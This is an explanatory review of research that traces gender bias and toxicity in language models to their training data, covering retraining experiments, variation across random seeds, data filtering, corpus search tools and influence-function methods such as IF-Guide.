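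A model that copies the data accurately can therefore still get a low score. It is still fair to criticize a model for preferring "he" in "We appreciate that he's here", as 22 of the 28 models did. But a standard of equal probability sets $D(P)$ to zero, as RedditBias does, so it cannot separate model bias from data bias.

### What the pronoun ratio does not explain

The overall pronoun ratio in the Pile, which favours "he", does not fully explain the preferences of models trained on it. These models do prefer "he" on WinoBias and Winogender. The smallest Pythia, with 70 million parameters, comes close to what the ratio alone would produce, preferring "he" by 94 points on WinoBias and treating only 5 per cent of pairs as neutral. On the new sentences, however, GPT-J and the three largest standard Pythia models prefer "she".

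The deduplicated models are even harder to explain. Removing duplicates from the Pile moved Pythia 1.4B from a 61-point preference for "he" to a 56-point preference for "she", and moved Pythia 6.9B in the opposite direction. Deduplication probably didn't change the pronoun ratio enough to cause these shifts, and it couldn't have changed the ratio in both directions at once.

The preferences are also too large for a pronoun ratio of 2.4 to produce. By the paper's scale, Pythia 6.9B reached 90 per cent neutral on the five-word set only when the researchers allowed one version to be around 1,000 times as probable as the other.

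Part of the answer may lie in where the pronoun stands. At least half of the sentences in the five-word set begin with it. For these,

$$\frac{p(s_F)}{p(s_M)}=\frac{p(\text{She}\mid\text{start})}{p(\text{He}\mid\text{start})}\cdot\frac{p(\text{rest}\mid\text{She})}{p(\text{rest}\mid\text{He})}.$$

The first fraction measures the model's pronoun preference without a prompt. Because it is the same for every such sentence, it can shift thousands of pairs in one direction, whatever words they contain.

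Some software may leave out the first word's probability. OPT, Llama 2 and the Mistral models normally receive a marker before the text, so the first word gets a probability. Pythia, GPT-J, MPT and OLMo normally don't, and common scoring code then skips the first word. On the five-word set, all nine models in the first group favored "he", while 11 of the 19 in the second favored "she". All 28 favored "he" in WinoBias and Winogender, where the pronoun typically comes after eight or nine words and its probability is always included.

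This pattern fits the idea that the default pronoun causes much of the result, but it doesn't prove that the code skipped the first word. Belem and colleagues have released the code, so anyone can check. If it did skip the first word, the preference for "she" is weak evidence against the pronoun ratio, because in many sentences the test never measured the pronoun's probability. The large gaps would then need another explanation, perhaps that these models predict erratically after a single word.

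Chance differences between training runs may matter too. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 16 reward models, which score other models' answers during post-training, on Winogender. Six leaned male, four leaned female, and six showed no clear preference. The paper examined five more closely and found no shared direction, although their training data partly overlapped.

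### Phrases, ChatGPT's style and other training data

A phrase can be gendered even if each of its words has a neutral score. "Painted" might occur equally often near both pronouns, and so might "nails", since men hammer them, but "painted her nails" is much more common than "painted his nails". Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, found a similar problem when they tried to remove such associations from training data. In the dataset for one of their two classification tasks, deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, 2,368 examples with the word "nobody" had the label "contradiction" and only 13 did not.

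They reweighted the training examples so that thousands of single words became less informative about the label, but this strengthened the associations between labels and pairs of adjacent words. Models trained on the reweighted data were somewhat less biased, but still clearly biased. Their tasks did not involve pronouns, but the result makes it plausible that UnStereoEval's sentences contain gendered phrases made of neutral words. Belem and colleagues looked for hidden patterns by reading the sentences and grouping similar ones, and found no obvious ones, but they do not report counting phrases in the Pile.

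The word filter can also miss obvious clues to gender. Even at the strictest threshold, it passed a sentence that began "John is passionate about helping others", and only ChatGPT's check for unlikely sentences removed it.

ChatGPT wrote some of the test sentences for "she" and others for "he", and may have used different styles for each despite instructions to be neutral. Most models preferred "she" in "She is a role model, inspiring individuals to pursue their dreams fearlessly", and "he" in a sentence about focusing a microscope. If ChatGPT's sentences follow the habits of human writers, a model that learned those habits should prefer the original sentence to the copy with the other pronoun, as in RedditBias. This would lower the fairness score without creating an overall preference for either pronoun, because the originals include both. Reporting results separately for sentences first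 written with "she" and with "he" would reveal the effect.

The Pile is also only a substitute for the real training data of many of the models. GPT-J and the 14 Pythia models were trained on it, and OPT was trained partly on it. The other nine were trained on different data, which Belem and colleagues argue the Pile is large and varied enough to approximate. Pronoun ratios range from 1.6 to 2.9 across public corpora, so it is doubtful that the approximation is close enough for a test with a limit of 1.65.

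### Selecting sentences and counting phrases

UnStereoEval tries to choose words without gender associations in the training data, whereas researchers using natural prompts have to measure the associations of whatever words the author used. This gives researchers more control and makes it possible to write thousands of sentences on any subject. But because the sentences are written only for the test, they have no human-written ending to serve as a baseline, and some, like "With determination, she crossed the precipice", are unlike anything most people write.

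A study could combine the two approaches by running the caption experiment on text from the Pile and keeping only openings whose wording favours neither gender. The model's target would then be the pronoun ratio in the text that follows similar openings, rather than an even split.

Tools for counting phrases on this scale exist. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares the probabilities that Pythia models give to words with the frequencies of sequences of one to five words in the Pile, using a shorter sequence when a longer one is too rare. The same counts could show how often "he" and "she" follow "we appreciate that" in the training text, though the study is not about gender. No later study seems to have done this for UnStereoEval's sentences.

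Even five words may be too few. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had models choose "he" or "she" in 360 sentence frames. In one, a mechanic tells a customer that "he" or "she" has finished the repair. They then added an opening sentence with a pronoun that referred to the other person, here the customer. The added sentence contained no information about the mechanic, but the models' choices changed substantially. The correlation with human gender stereotypes weakened or disappeared, and the other person's pronoun became the best predictor of the model's choice. In 19 to 52 per cent of cases, depending on the model, repetition of the earlier pronoun could not explain the effect.

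A score based on the words of one sentence therefore misses an influence that can matter more than any of those words. Kumar and colleagues compared the models' choices with people's ratings of stereotypes, not with training text, so the effect could come from the data. In ordinary writing, a second pronoun often refers to the same person as the first, and a model may have learned to apply this pattern too broadly. Longer matches would help test this, but they are rarer, and counts alone cannot show that the pronoun ratio causes the preference for "he". Showing that would require changing the ratio and retraining the model.

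## Pythia and later experiments: changing the training data and retraining

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues tried part of this in *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the Pythia models. They changed the pronouns in some of the training text and trained four of the models on it.

Let $M(d,m,s)$ be the skew that a model shows on a fixed set of prompts after training on text $d$, with design and training method $m$ and random seed $s$. The effect of replacing text $d_0$ with text $d_1$ is

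$$M(d_1,m,s)-M(d_0,m,s).$$

The two models differ only in their training text, so the text must have caused the difference in their behavior. If a researcher keeps the text and changes the design or the seed, the text cannot be the cause. When researchers compare finished models from different companies, as Meta did with OPT, GPT-3 and PaLM, the text, design and seed all differ at once.

This method does not require $D(P)$, the skew in the training text after comparable openings. Both terms are model outputs on the same prompts, so the contexts match, and the scorer's errors cancel if it is equally wrong about both models. But the result doesn't show whether the model amplifies bias unless a researcher also measures how much the skew in the text changed. If an edit lowers the share of "he" after certain openings in the training text by 10 points and the model's share falls by 15, the model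 amplifies the change.

### The Pythia pronoun experiment

The Pythia models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Within each version of the Pile, original or deduplicated, every size was trained on the same text in the same order. The developers saved 154 checkpoints per model and published tools for reconstructing each batch of training text. A researcher can therefore resume training from a checkpoint on an edited version of the text that originally came next.

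Biderman and colleagues changed the training data for four Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the deduplicated Pile. They resumed training each model from the point where 21 billion of the 300 billion training tokens (7 per cent) remained, and replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also ran a longer version covering the last 63 billion tokens (21 per cent). The original models, trained on the same text with the pronouns unchanged, served as controls.

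The researchers had to adapt both bias tests. For WinoBias, they gave the model a sentence about two workers, such as a mover who asks a librarian where the books are, and asked whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". The score is the share of stereotypical answers, and 50 per cent means no bias. For CrowS-Pairs, they used a revised English version and counted how often the model assigned lower perplexity to the more stereotypical sentence in a pair.

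Training on the edited text reduced stereotypical answers on WinoBias at every model size, and the largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. CrowS-Pairs scores also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. The paper reports these results only in charts. The CrowS-Pairs scores fluctuated during training, and Biderman and colleagues leave open whether the models' bias was changing or the benchmark was unreliable. Performance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, barely declined.

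The experiment is good evidence that the pronouns in the training text affect both scores, but weaker evidence about occupational stereotypes. A model that answered "her" to every WinoBias question would score 50 per cent if the questions were evenly split between the two pronouns. A general shift towards "her" could therefore lower the score even if the model still associated men more with mechanics than with nurses. But that shift could not push the score below 50 per cent, as happened with the largest model, so that model must have changed in some other way too. The edit doesn't obviously explain this other change, because the edited text calls nurses "she" as well. With only one edited run per size, the change could be due to chance.

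The result is also weak evidence of how much of Pythia's original bias came from the Pile. The researchers made most of the pronouns feminine instead of balancing them, which is a much larger change than any developer would make. The deduplicated Pile has 207 billion tokens, so the models went through it about one and a half times. Even the longer edit fell entirely within the second pass, so the models had already trained on most of the edited passages with their original pronouns. Training also makes its smallest adjustments near the end. For these reasons, we can't estimate the effect of editing all the text by scaling up the effect of editing 7 per cent of it.

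Running the edited models on UnStereoEval's sentences would show whether the pronoun ratio affects preferences there too. No study seems to have done so.

### How much depends on the random seed

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT 25 times on the same Wikipedia articles and books, using a different random seed each time.

To measure gender bias, they trained a small classifier on top of each BERT to decide whom a pronoun refers to, and tested it on Winogender's sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score is the correlation between the classifier's gender lean for each occupation and that occupation's gender mix in American labour statistics. It averaged 0.42 but ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed. Accuracy on the same sentences barely varied, at 62.6 per cent plus or minus 1.2 points. Some of the spread in bias came from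 training the classifiers, but much of it came from pretraining.

All 25 models learned from the same text, so $D(P)$ was the same for all of them. Someone who had tested only the run with 0.7 might have blamed the data for a strong stereotype. Someone who had tested only the run with 0.1 might have praised BERT for resisting it. If $M_s$ is the skew of the run with seed $s$ and $\bar M$ the average over many seeds, then

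$$M_s-D=\underbrace{(\bar M-D)}_{\text{what training usually adds}}+\underbrace{(M_s-\bar M)}_{\text{chance in this run}}.$$

A study of one model measures only the sum of model bias and data bias. This applies to most of the results on GPT-2, DialoGPT and OLMo 7B, each of which is a single training run.

Sellam and colleagues also changed the data, training each of the 25 models for another 50,000 steps on text in which they had randomly swapped gendered pronouns, which weakens the link between pronouns and occupations. The average bias score fell from 0.42 to 0.26. They also trained 25 new models on the swapped text from the start, and these averaged 0.19. The difference between 0.26 and 0.19 was not statistically significant ($p=0.13$).

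Each further-trained model had an original with the same seed, so the researchers could compare them in pairs. Scores fell by 0.162 on average ($p = 0.001$). A single comparison between unrelated runs would have been much less reliable. The further-trained models scored from about 0.0 to 0.4. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the two groups' ranges imply standard deviations of about 0.15 and 0.10, and a randomly chosen further-trained model would look more biased than a randomly chosen original nearly one time in five.

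The design has some small flaws. The further-trained models had 2.5 per cent more training than the originals, and the new models learned with fewer hidden words per passage (20 instead of 80). The remaining correlation of 0.19 also need not come from BERT's pretraining text. Names and titles can still reveal gender after a pronoun swap, and the classifier learned its task from a separate collection of ordinary text, which may have its own stereotypes.

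The seed also affects which occupations look biased. In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022), bias scores for individual professions correlated at only about 0.60 between runs with different seeds. If each score combines a part shared by all runs with independent random variation, the shared part makes up about 60 per cent of the variance. Averaging five runs would raise that to about 88 per cent. The shared part doesn't all come from the data, because the runs also use the same design and test sentences.

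The test may cause much of the apparent variation. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Apart from two unstable runs, accuracy on general tasks was nearly the same across seeds, though the models often gave different answers to the same question. Gender bias scores varied widely. The researchers suspect that this variation comes from small benchmarks with poor test items rather than real differences in bias. The same may be true of the 19-point spread that Yahia and colleagues found for bias about physical appearance.

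Splitting a benchmark's items into two random halves would help show whether the differences between runs are more than noise. If the runs that score high on one half also score high on the other, they differ in whatever the benchmark measures. If not, most of the variation is noise.

### Removing toxic text and Reddit-linked pages

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the largest set of retraining experiments on toxicity in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each from scratch on different versions of C4 and the Pile, then measured toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts, again with 25 continuations per prompt.

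| Training text | Share kept | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4, all | 100% | 41.8% | 84.6% |
| C4, documents scoring up to 0.7 | 86% | 34.8% | 71.3% |
| C4, documents scoring up to 0.3 | 61% | 19.8% | 55.0% |
| C4, without the least toxic documents | 92% | 49.6% | 87.8% |
| The Pile, all | 100% | 44.4% | 88.9% |
| The Pile, documents scoring up to 0.3 | 60% | 31.4% | 78.5% |
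| The Pile, without Reddit-linked pages | 93% | 42.1% | 88.0% |
| The Pile, without Wikipedia | 98% | 49.4% | 89.0% |

The filtering results agree with those of Welbl and colleagues. In the fourth row, removing the *least* toxic 8 per cent of C4 raised the score by nearly 8 points, so the improvement from filtering can't come only from having less text.

The row for Reddit-linked pages is the most relevant because the prompts come from OpenWebText, a collection of such pages. The Pile includes OpenWebText2, a later collection built in the same way. A model trained without OpenWebText2 still had a toxicity probability of 42.1 per cent on harmless prompts. This is 2.3 points lower than for the model trained on the full Pile, or 3.3 points lower by another table in the paper, which gives 45.4 per cent for what appears to be the same full-Pile model. Most of the toxic continuations therefore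 don't depend on training with OpenWebText2, although some of the same pages may also be in the web crawl that stayed in the Pile.

Removing Wikipedia, which made up only 2 per cent of the text, changed the score more than removing the Reddit-linked pages did. Encyclopedic text may be unusually effective at moderating a model's output, but Longpre and colleagues trained each version only once, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

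Longpre and colleagues' experiments with quality filters also suggest caution. They used a classifier that gives higher scores to documents resembling Wikipedia and books, and trained four models on text that scored above different thresholds. Toxicity probability on harmless prompts rose from 41.8 per cent for the unfiltered model to between 44.0 and 46.0 per cent for these four. But it also rose, to 44.3 per cent, when they removed the *highest*-quality documents instead. They conclude that a single quality score cannot explain this behaviour. A simpler possibility is that the unfiltered model, the baseline for all five comparisons, scored unusually low by chance. Training it again with several seeds would test this.

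Removing toxic text also has drawbacks. Models trained on C4 with the strictest filter were worse at learning to recognise hate speech, and their scores on question-answering tasks fell by an average of 2.7 per cent.

### Adding toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a case where adding toxic text to the training data made the finished model better, so toxic training text does not simply produce toxic output.

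They trained 1-billion-parameter versions of OLMo on a fixed amount of C4 plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share rose from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of 5 points, and they trained two models with different seeds for each mix. They then tried to make the models less toxic using a written instruction to be respectful, supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) and DPO (which trains a model to prefer some answers over others). They also tried steering, which finds the internal activity associated with toxicity and shifts it in the other direction while the model writes.

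The table gives their toxicity scores on 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, from 0 to 100.

| Method used after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without further treatment, the model trained partly on 4chan was much more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone, but with each of the treatments it was less toxic. The benefit shrank as the share of 4chan data grew. With DPO, the toxicity score was 13.0 at 10 per cent 4chan, 13.2 at 15 per cent and 16.0 at 20 per cent.

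Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They measure the entanglement of a concept $i$, whose direction is the unit vector $v_i$, by its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal E_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|.$$

If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction may overlap heavily with those of unrelated concepts, so suppressing it would damage them too. In a tiny artificial model, the researchers found that a pattern overlapped less with others as its share of the training data rose. In OLMo, they trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activity of each attention head, a component of the model. On average, these classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25 per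 cent 4chan than in the one trained on C4 alone, and a few heads detected toxicity especially well.

A one-point improvement is small compared with the large differences in the table that it would have to explain, though the few specialised heads may matter more than the average. The models trained on 4chan data also had more training text in total, because the researchers added it to a fixed amount of C4. A control with the same amount of harmless forum conversation would show whether the toxicity mattered or just the extra text. Strong steering made the 4chan model considerably worse at predicting ordinary web text. But with DPO, the two models predicted such text about equally well, so damage to the model's general abilities can't explain the fall from 29.7 to 13.0.

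The result is another reason not to infer an assistant's training data from its toxicity score. A model seems to learn from toxic text both how to write abuse and how to recognize it, and post-training can use the ability to recognize abuse to suppress the ability to write it.

### Partisan text and later training

Text that isn't abusive can also make a model unfair. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng and colleagues continued pretraining existing models on partisan news and Reddit text. They measured the models' political leanings on social and economic questions, then tested how well the models detected hate speech and misinformation. Models with different leanings judged hate speech differently depending on its target, and misinformation differently depending on its source. The researchers conclude that non-toxic text with subtle imbalances can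 cause unfair decisions. A toxicity filter would leave most of that text in place.

The study added the partisan text after the original pretraining, as in the experiment that trained GPT-2 further on clean and toxic web pages. It shows that partisan text can change a model's behaviour, but not how much of the original model's political leaning came from its first round of pretraining. Left-wing and right-wing sources also write about different subjects, so the effect may not come only from their opinions.

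In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied where cognitive biases in models come from. These biases are systematic errors of judgement, such as choosing differently when the same options are described in another way. The researchers fine-tuned models with several seeds to measure how much the biases varied by chance, then swapped instruction datasets between base models. Chance had some effect, but models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data.

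This points to pretraining as the main source of the pattern, but the effect of the pretraining text can't be isolated because the base models also differed in design. The result fits the finding that OLMo 3's occupational stereotypes persisted even though post-training changed the overall share of women. Separating text from design would require pretraining models of the same design on different texts before swapping the instruction data.

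### Small models as a cheap substitute

Retraining takes a lot of compute. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia took 33,500 GPU-hours to train, so repeating its last 7 per cent would take about 2,350. Training it from scratch with 25 seeds, as Sellam and colleagues did with the much smaller BERT, would take more than 800,000. Researchers can try to estimate a document's influence without retraining, but they still need some retraining to check the estimates.

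In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) propose using very small training sets instead. BabyLMs are models trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of 13. The one they chose has a BERT-like design and takes about 30 GPU-hours to train, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

The researchers offer three kinds of evidence that the BabyLM can stand in for BERT. First, models that perform better also tend to show more bias, with a correlation of 0.83 among nine BabyLMs and 0.75 among 16 standard models. Second, male terms outnumber female ones in both models' training texts, by 2 to 1 in the BabyLM text and 1.4 to 1 in a reconstruction of BERT's. Third, the BabyLM and BERT responded alike to a range of debiasing methods. The correlation between their changes in bias and performance was 0.98.

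The last figure is weaker evidence than it seems. It is a canonical correlation, calculated by weighting bias and performance so that the two models match as closely as possible. The paper describes only about eight variants of the methods, and with so few data points this kind of correlation tends to be high even when the real similarity is modest. The paper's charts are more convincing because they show that most methods moved both models' bias in the same direction, though by different amounts.

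Because their experiments were inexpensive, Trhlik and colleagues could include controls that larger studies often lack. In one experiment they added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered term, which made the training text 59 per cent longer. In the control they added the same number of duplicate sentences, chosen at random. Models trained on either version learned grammar and general knowledge more slowly, but only the swapped copies reduced bias substantially. The result held across four different seeds.

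They also tested whether toxic text causes social bias. Deleting toxic and hateful sentences, about 3 per cent of the text, reduced bias significantly. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences did not reduce it as much. But when they had a language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely without changing their meaning, bias fell surprisingly little.

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that toxicity itself drives bias, and suggest that the rewriting model may have introduced biases of its own. But a polite rewrite can keep a stereotype, so the rewriting result may also mean that the content of the sentences matters more than their abusive wording. Deleting toxic sentences also removes many mentions of minorities, which deleting random sentences does not, so a better control would delete harmless sentences that mention the same groups equally often.

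The researchers recommend using BabyLMs to explore ideas, which would then need to be confirmed on larger models. They measured bias with CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which compare prepared stereotypical and less stereotypical wordings. Their BabyLM learned to fill in hidden words, so its results may not carry over to models that continue natural prompts. In the Pythia experiment, the same pronoun edit had larger effects on larger models, so results from a small model could show the correct direction of an effect but badly underestimate its size.

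At any scale, replacing "he" with "she" can also leave a pronoun that doesn't fit the rest of the sentence, as in RedditBias's swapped copies, or make a true statement about a historical figure false. The model learns from these errors too, so the measured effect comes from the whole edit, not just the change in pronoun ratio.

### Why there is no single percentage for the data

Even a researcher with unlimited computing power could not say in general that, for example, 70 per cent of a model's bias comes from its data, because the effect of the data depends on how the developer uses it.

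Suppose an occupation leans male by 20 points in the training text and learning multiplies every skew by 1.5, so the model leans male by 30 points. Balancing the text would remove all 30 points, so by this measure the data is responsible for 100 per cent of the skew. Correcting the learning method so that it no longer amplifies skews would remove 10 points, which makes the model responsible for a third by the same measure. The shares add up to 133 per cent because those 10 points depend on both causes and are counted twice.

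The OLMo experiment with 4chan is a more extreme example. Adding 4chan to the training data raised toxicity by 14.9 points without DPO and lowered it by 16.7 points with DPO. DPO lowered toxicity by 1.5 points in the model trained on C4 alone and by 33.1 points in the model also trained on 4chan. Averaging the two effects of adding 4chan gives a reduction of only 0.9 points, which hides how much the training data mattered.

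The difference $M(P)-D(P)$ is still well defined for a particular model, corpus and set of prompts. In the first example it is 10 points, but halving the skew in the text would halve it to 5, so it is not a fixed property of the learning method. A developer deciding whether to filter a corpus needs to know how filtering would change the finished product, so the retrained model should go through the same post-training as the original before anyone compares their scores.

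## Influence functions and text search: tracing an output to training documents

Retraining shows how a change to the training text affects a model in general, but a researcher with one insulting continuation usually wants to know which documents it came from. Data attribution methods estimate which training documents caused a given output. They need much less compute than retraining, but their estimates are less certain.

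### Searching the training text

The simplest check is to search the training corpus for the prompt and its original ending. If both are there, the model may be reproducing memorized text.

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, built tools for searching ten corpora, including OpenWebText, C4 and the Pile. They searched four of the corpora, not including OpenWebText, for test items from 82 benchmarks, and counted an item as present if a single document contained all its parts. They report that 67 of the benchmarks did not appear, but that RedPajama, one of the four, contained every item of one reasoning test.

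Faster tools sort the corpus in advance. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) lists every position in the text and sorts the positions alphabetically by the words that follow. All the positions where "the nurse said" begins are then next to one another in the list, so the program can count them by finding only the first and last. Counting takes less than 20 milliseconds on average in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens.

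The same index gives a rough version of $D(P)$. For a context $c$ and a next token $w$, the estimate is

$$P(w\mid c)=\frac{\mathrm{count}(cw)}{\mathrm{count}(c)}.$$

If $c$ never occurs in the corpus, the program drops tokens from the beginning of $c$ until it finds a match. In documents held out from the Pile, the typical match covered only the last six tokens. Prompts in RealToxicityPrompts average about 12 tokens, so the program could easily drop the word that names a group. At more than half of the positions, the matching passages all continued with the same token, so the estimate gave that token a probability of 1 and every other token 0. A prompt taken from the corpus itself would match in full, but perhaps only in its own document, where it has a single continuation.

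*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds the longest stretches of a model's response that occur word for word in the training data, keeps those that are long or contain rare words, and shows up to ten documents for each. It searches all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train a version of OLMo 2, including the post-training data, in about 4.5 seconds.

A match in the actual training corpus proves that the developer's data contained those words, but not that they caused the output, and Liu and colleagues warn users against inferring that they did. If thousands of other pages contain similar statements, the model might have produced the same sentence without the matching page.

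Finding no match proves little either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, because each new name broke the match. Stereotypes are at least as easy to reword as code, so a text search could miss their source for the same reason.

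Most model output isn't copied at length from training data. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that generated sequences of more than six words were almost always new. However, *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) found that larger Pythia models copied more, as did models restricted to more likely words, so researchers can't assume that copying is rare in every model they test.

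No study seems to have run this search for RealToxicityPrompts, BOLD or RedditBias. Searching OpenWebText for the sentences in RealToxicityPrompts would be pointless, because Gehman and colleagues took them all from there. Searching the Pile, C4 or Dolma would be more useful, because researchers could then report results separately for prompts that were in a model's training data and prompts that were not.

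*Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) comes closest to this kind of tracing, with a statistical test that checks whether a model gives unusually high probability to even the least likely words of a text, as it might if it had trained on that text. The test flagged nothing in BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes, or in three other bias datasets. This is weaker evidence than a search would provide, and the paper acknowledges that no single test of this kind can guarantee that a model didn't train on a dataset.

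*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) warns that models may repeat memorised "safe" answers to public bias tests and so look fairer than they are. With natural prompts, reciting memorised text could raise or lower the score, because the recited ending is exactly as toxic as the original.

### How influence functions work

Influence functions don't depend on matching words. They estimate how much the loss on one output would change if one training document counted slightly more. (The loss is the penalty from pretraining.)

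Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all the documents. If document $x$ gets a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, the best parameters move in a direction that makes $x$ more probable. How far they move depends on how sharply the average loss rises as they leave their old position. A table of numbers called the Hessian, $H$, describes this curvature. The move then changes the loss on the output $q$:

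$$\frac{dL(q)}{d\varepsilon}=-\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x)$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. A negative result means the document makes the output more likely.

Suppose a corpus consists of two documents, "The nurse said that she" and "The nurse said that he". The model has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives "she" the probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Training settles at $\theta=0$, where both pronouns have a probability of 50 per cent. At that point the slope of the loss is −0.5 for "she" and 0.5 for "he", and $H=0.25$. If the output is "she", the influences of the two documents are

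$$-\frac{(-0.5)(-0.5)}{0.25}=-1\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\frac{(-0.5)(0.5)}{0.25}=+1.$$

Each document starts with a weight of one half. The formula predicts that adding 0.05 to the weight of the "she" document will lower the loss by 0.05, and retraining would lower it by 0.047. Removing the document means subtracting 0.5 from its weight. The formula then predicts that the probability of "she" will fall to 30 per cent, but it would actually fall to zero, since no remaining document contains the word.

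That error shrinks in a large corpus, where one document is a tiny part, but other errors do not. The formula assumes that the model has reached the lowest possible loss, but developers stop training language models before that point. For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

### Tracing bias in word embeddings

*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to word embeddings, a much simpler kind of model. A word embedding gives each word a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The researchers trained embeddings on Simple English Wikipedia and on 20 years of *New York Times* articles. Their main bias score measures how much closer science words are to male words than to female words, compared with arts words.

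Researchers estimated how removing each document from the training data would change the score. They then removed sets of documents, retrained the model several times with different seeds, and compared the actual changes with the estimates. Removing a single article changed the score too little to detect among the random differences between runs.

The estimates explained at least 98.5 per cent of the variance in the real changes. That figure is partly due to the choice of sets, many of which came from the two extremes, but the method clearly found documents that affected the score. Of 40 targeted sets, 38 changed the score significantly, compared with 2 of 36 random sets. Removing the ten Wikipedia articles that the method ranked highest cut the score by 40 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for ten articles chosen by a simpler method based on co-occurrence counts.

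Many of the *Times* articles that increased bias, including several obituaries, were about male scientists and engineers. One article that reduced bias described the obstacles facing women in astronomy. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, so a search for those words would have missed them.

Removing 0.07 per cent of the *Times* articles reversed the bias score. Brunet and colleagues attribute this to rare words in the test, such as "astronomy" and "hers", whose positions depend on few articles. Moving these words changes the average a lot. The reversal therefore doesn't show that the removed articles were responsible for the newspaper's bias, since the descriptions of men and women in the other 99.93 per cent were unchanged.

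### IF-Guide and toxic training text

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) used influence estimates in *IF-GUIDE* to make language models less toxic. They first trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on a billion tokens of OpenWebText. They took toxic prompts and endings from RealToxicityPrompts as the outputs to explain, ranked the training documents by their influence on those outputs, removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained.

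This standard method mostly failed. Removing up to 10 per cent of the documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10 per cent. Removing half reduced it by 33 per cent but raised perplexity by 21 per cent. One problem was that harmless common words could give documents high scores.

IF-Guide therefore subtracts each document's influence on non-toxic text and gives every token its own score. It selects high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2 per cent of the corpus, and starts with the documents where such tokens are most concentrated. If $T$ is the set of selected positions in a document, the new training loss is

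$$-\sum_{j\notin T}\log p(x_j\mid x_{<j})+\lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p(x_j\mid x_{<j}),$$

with $\lambda=1$. The first sum is ordinary pretraining. The second penalises the model for giving the selected tokens a high probability.

The researchers trained four models from scratch, with up to about a billion parameters, and compared IF-Guide with four other methods. One method removed documents containing banned words, and another removed documents scoring above 0.25 on the toxicity classifier Detoxify. The other two were DPO and RAD, which uses a second model to steer the choice of words during generation. The table gives toxicity probabilities over 25 continuations for a mix of toxic and non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

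| Method | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | Perplexity, Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.560 | 0.591 | 18.7 |
| Word filter | 0.390 | 0.448 | 18.5 |
| Toxicity filter | 0.304 | 0.357 | 18.6 |
| DPO | 0.330 | 0.433 | 19.1 |
| RAD | 0.094 | 0.138 | not reported |
| IF-Guide | 0.054 | 0.065 | 22.2 |

IF-Guide was the most effective single method here, although it made the larger model noticeably worse at predicting web text. But on BOLD's prompts, DPO did slightly better than IF-Guide for Pythia 1B (0.050 against 0.054), and RAD did better still (0.016).

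The toxicity filter also beat the standard influence method, cutting the smaller model's score by 46 per cent without worsening its perplexity. The comparison gave the filter an advantage, because the researchers replaced the text it removed and graded the outputs with the same classifier the filter used. Still, a classifier is probably worth trying first for finding toxic documents.

The penalty in IF-Guide makes it harder to trace bias to its source. Deleting a passage shows what the model would be like without it, but penalising the passage also trains the model to avoid such language. The fall from 0.591 to 0.065 therefore does not measure how much toxicity those tokens had caused.

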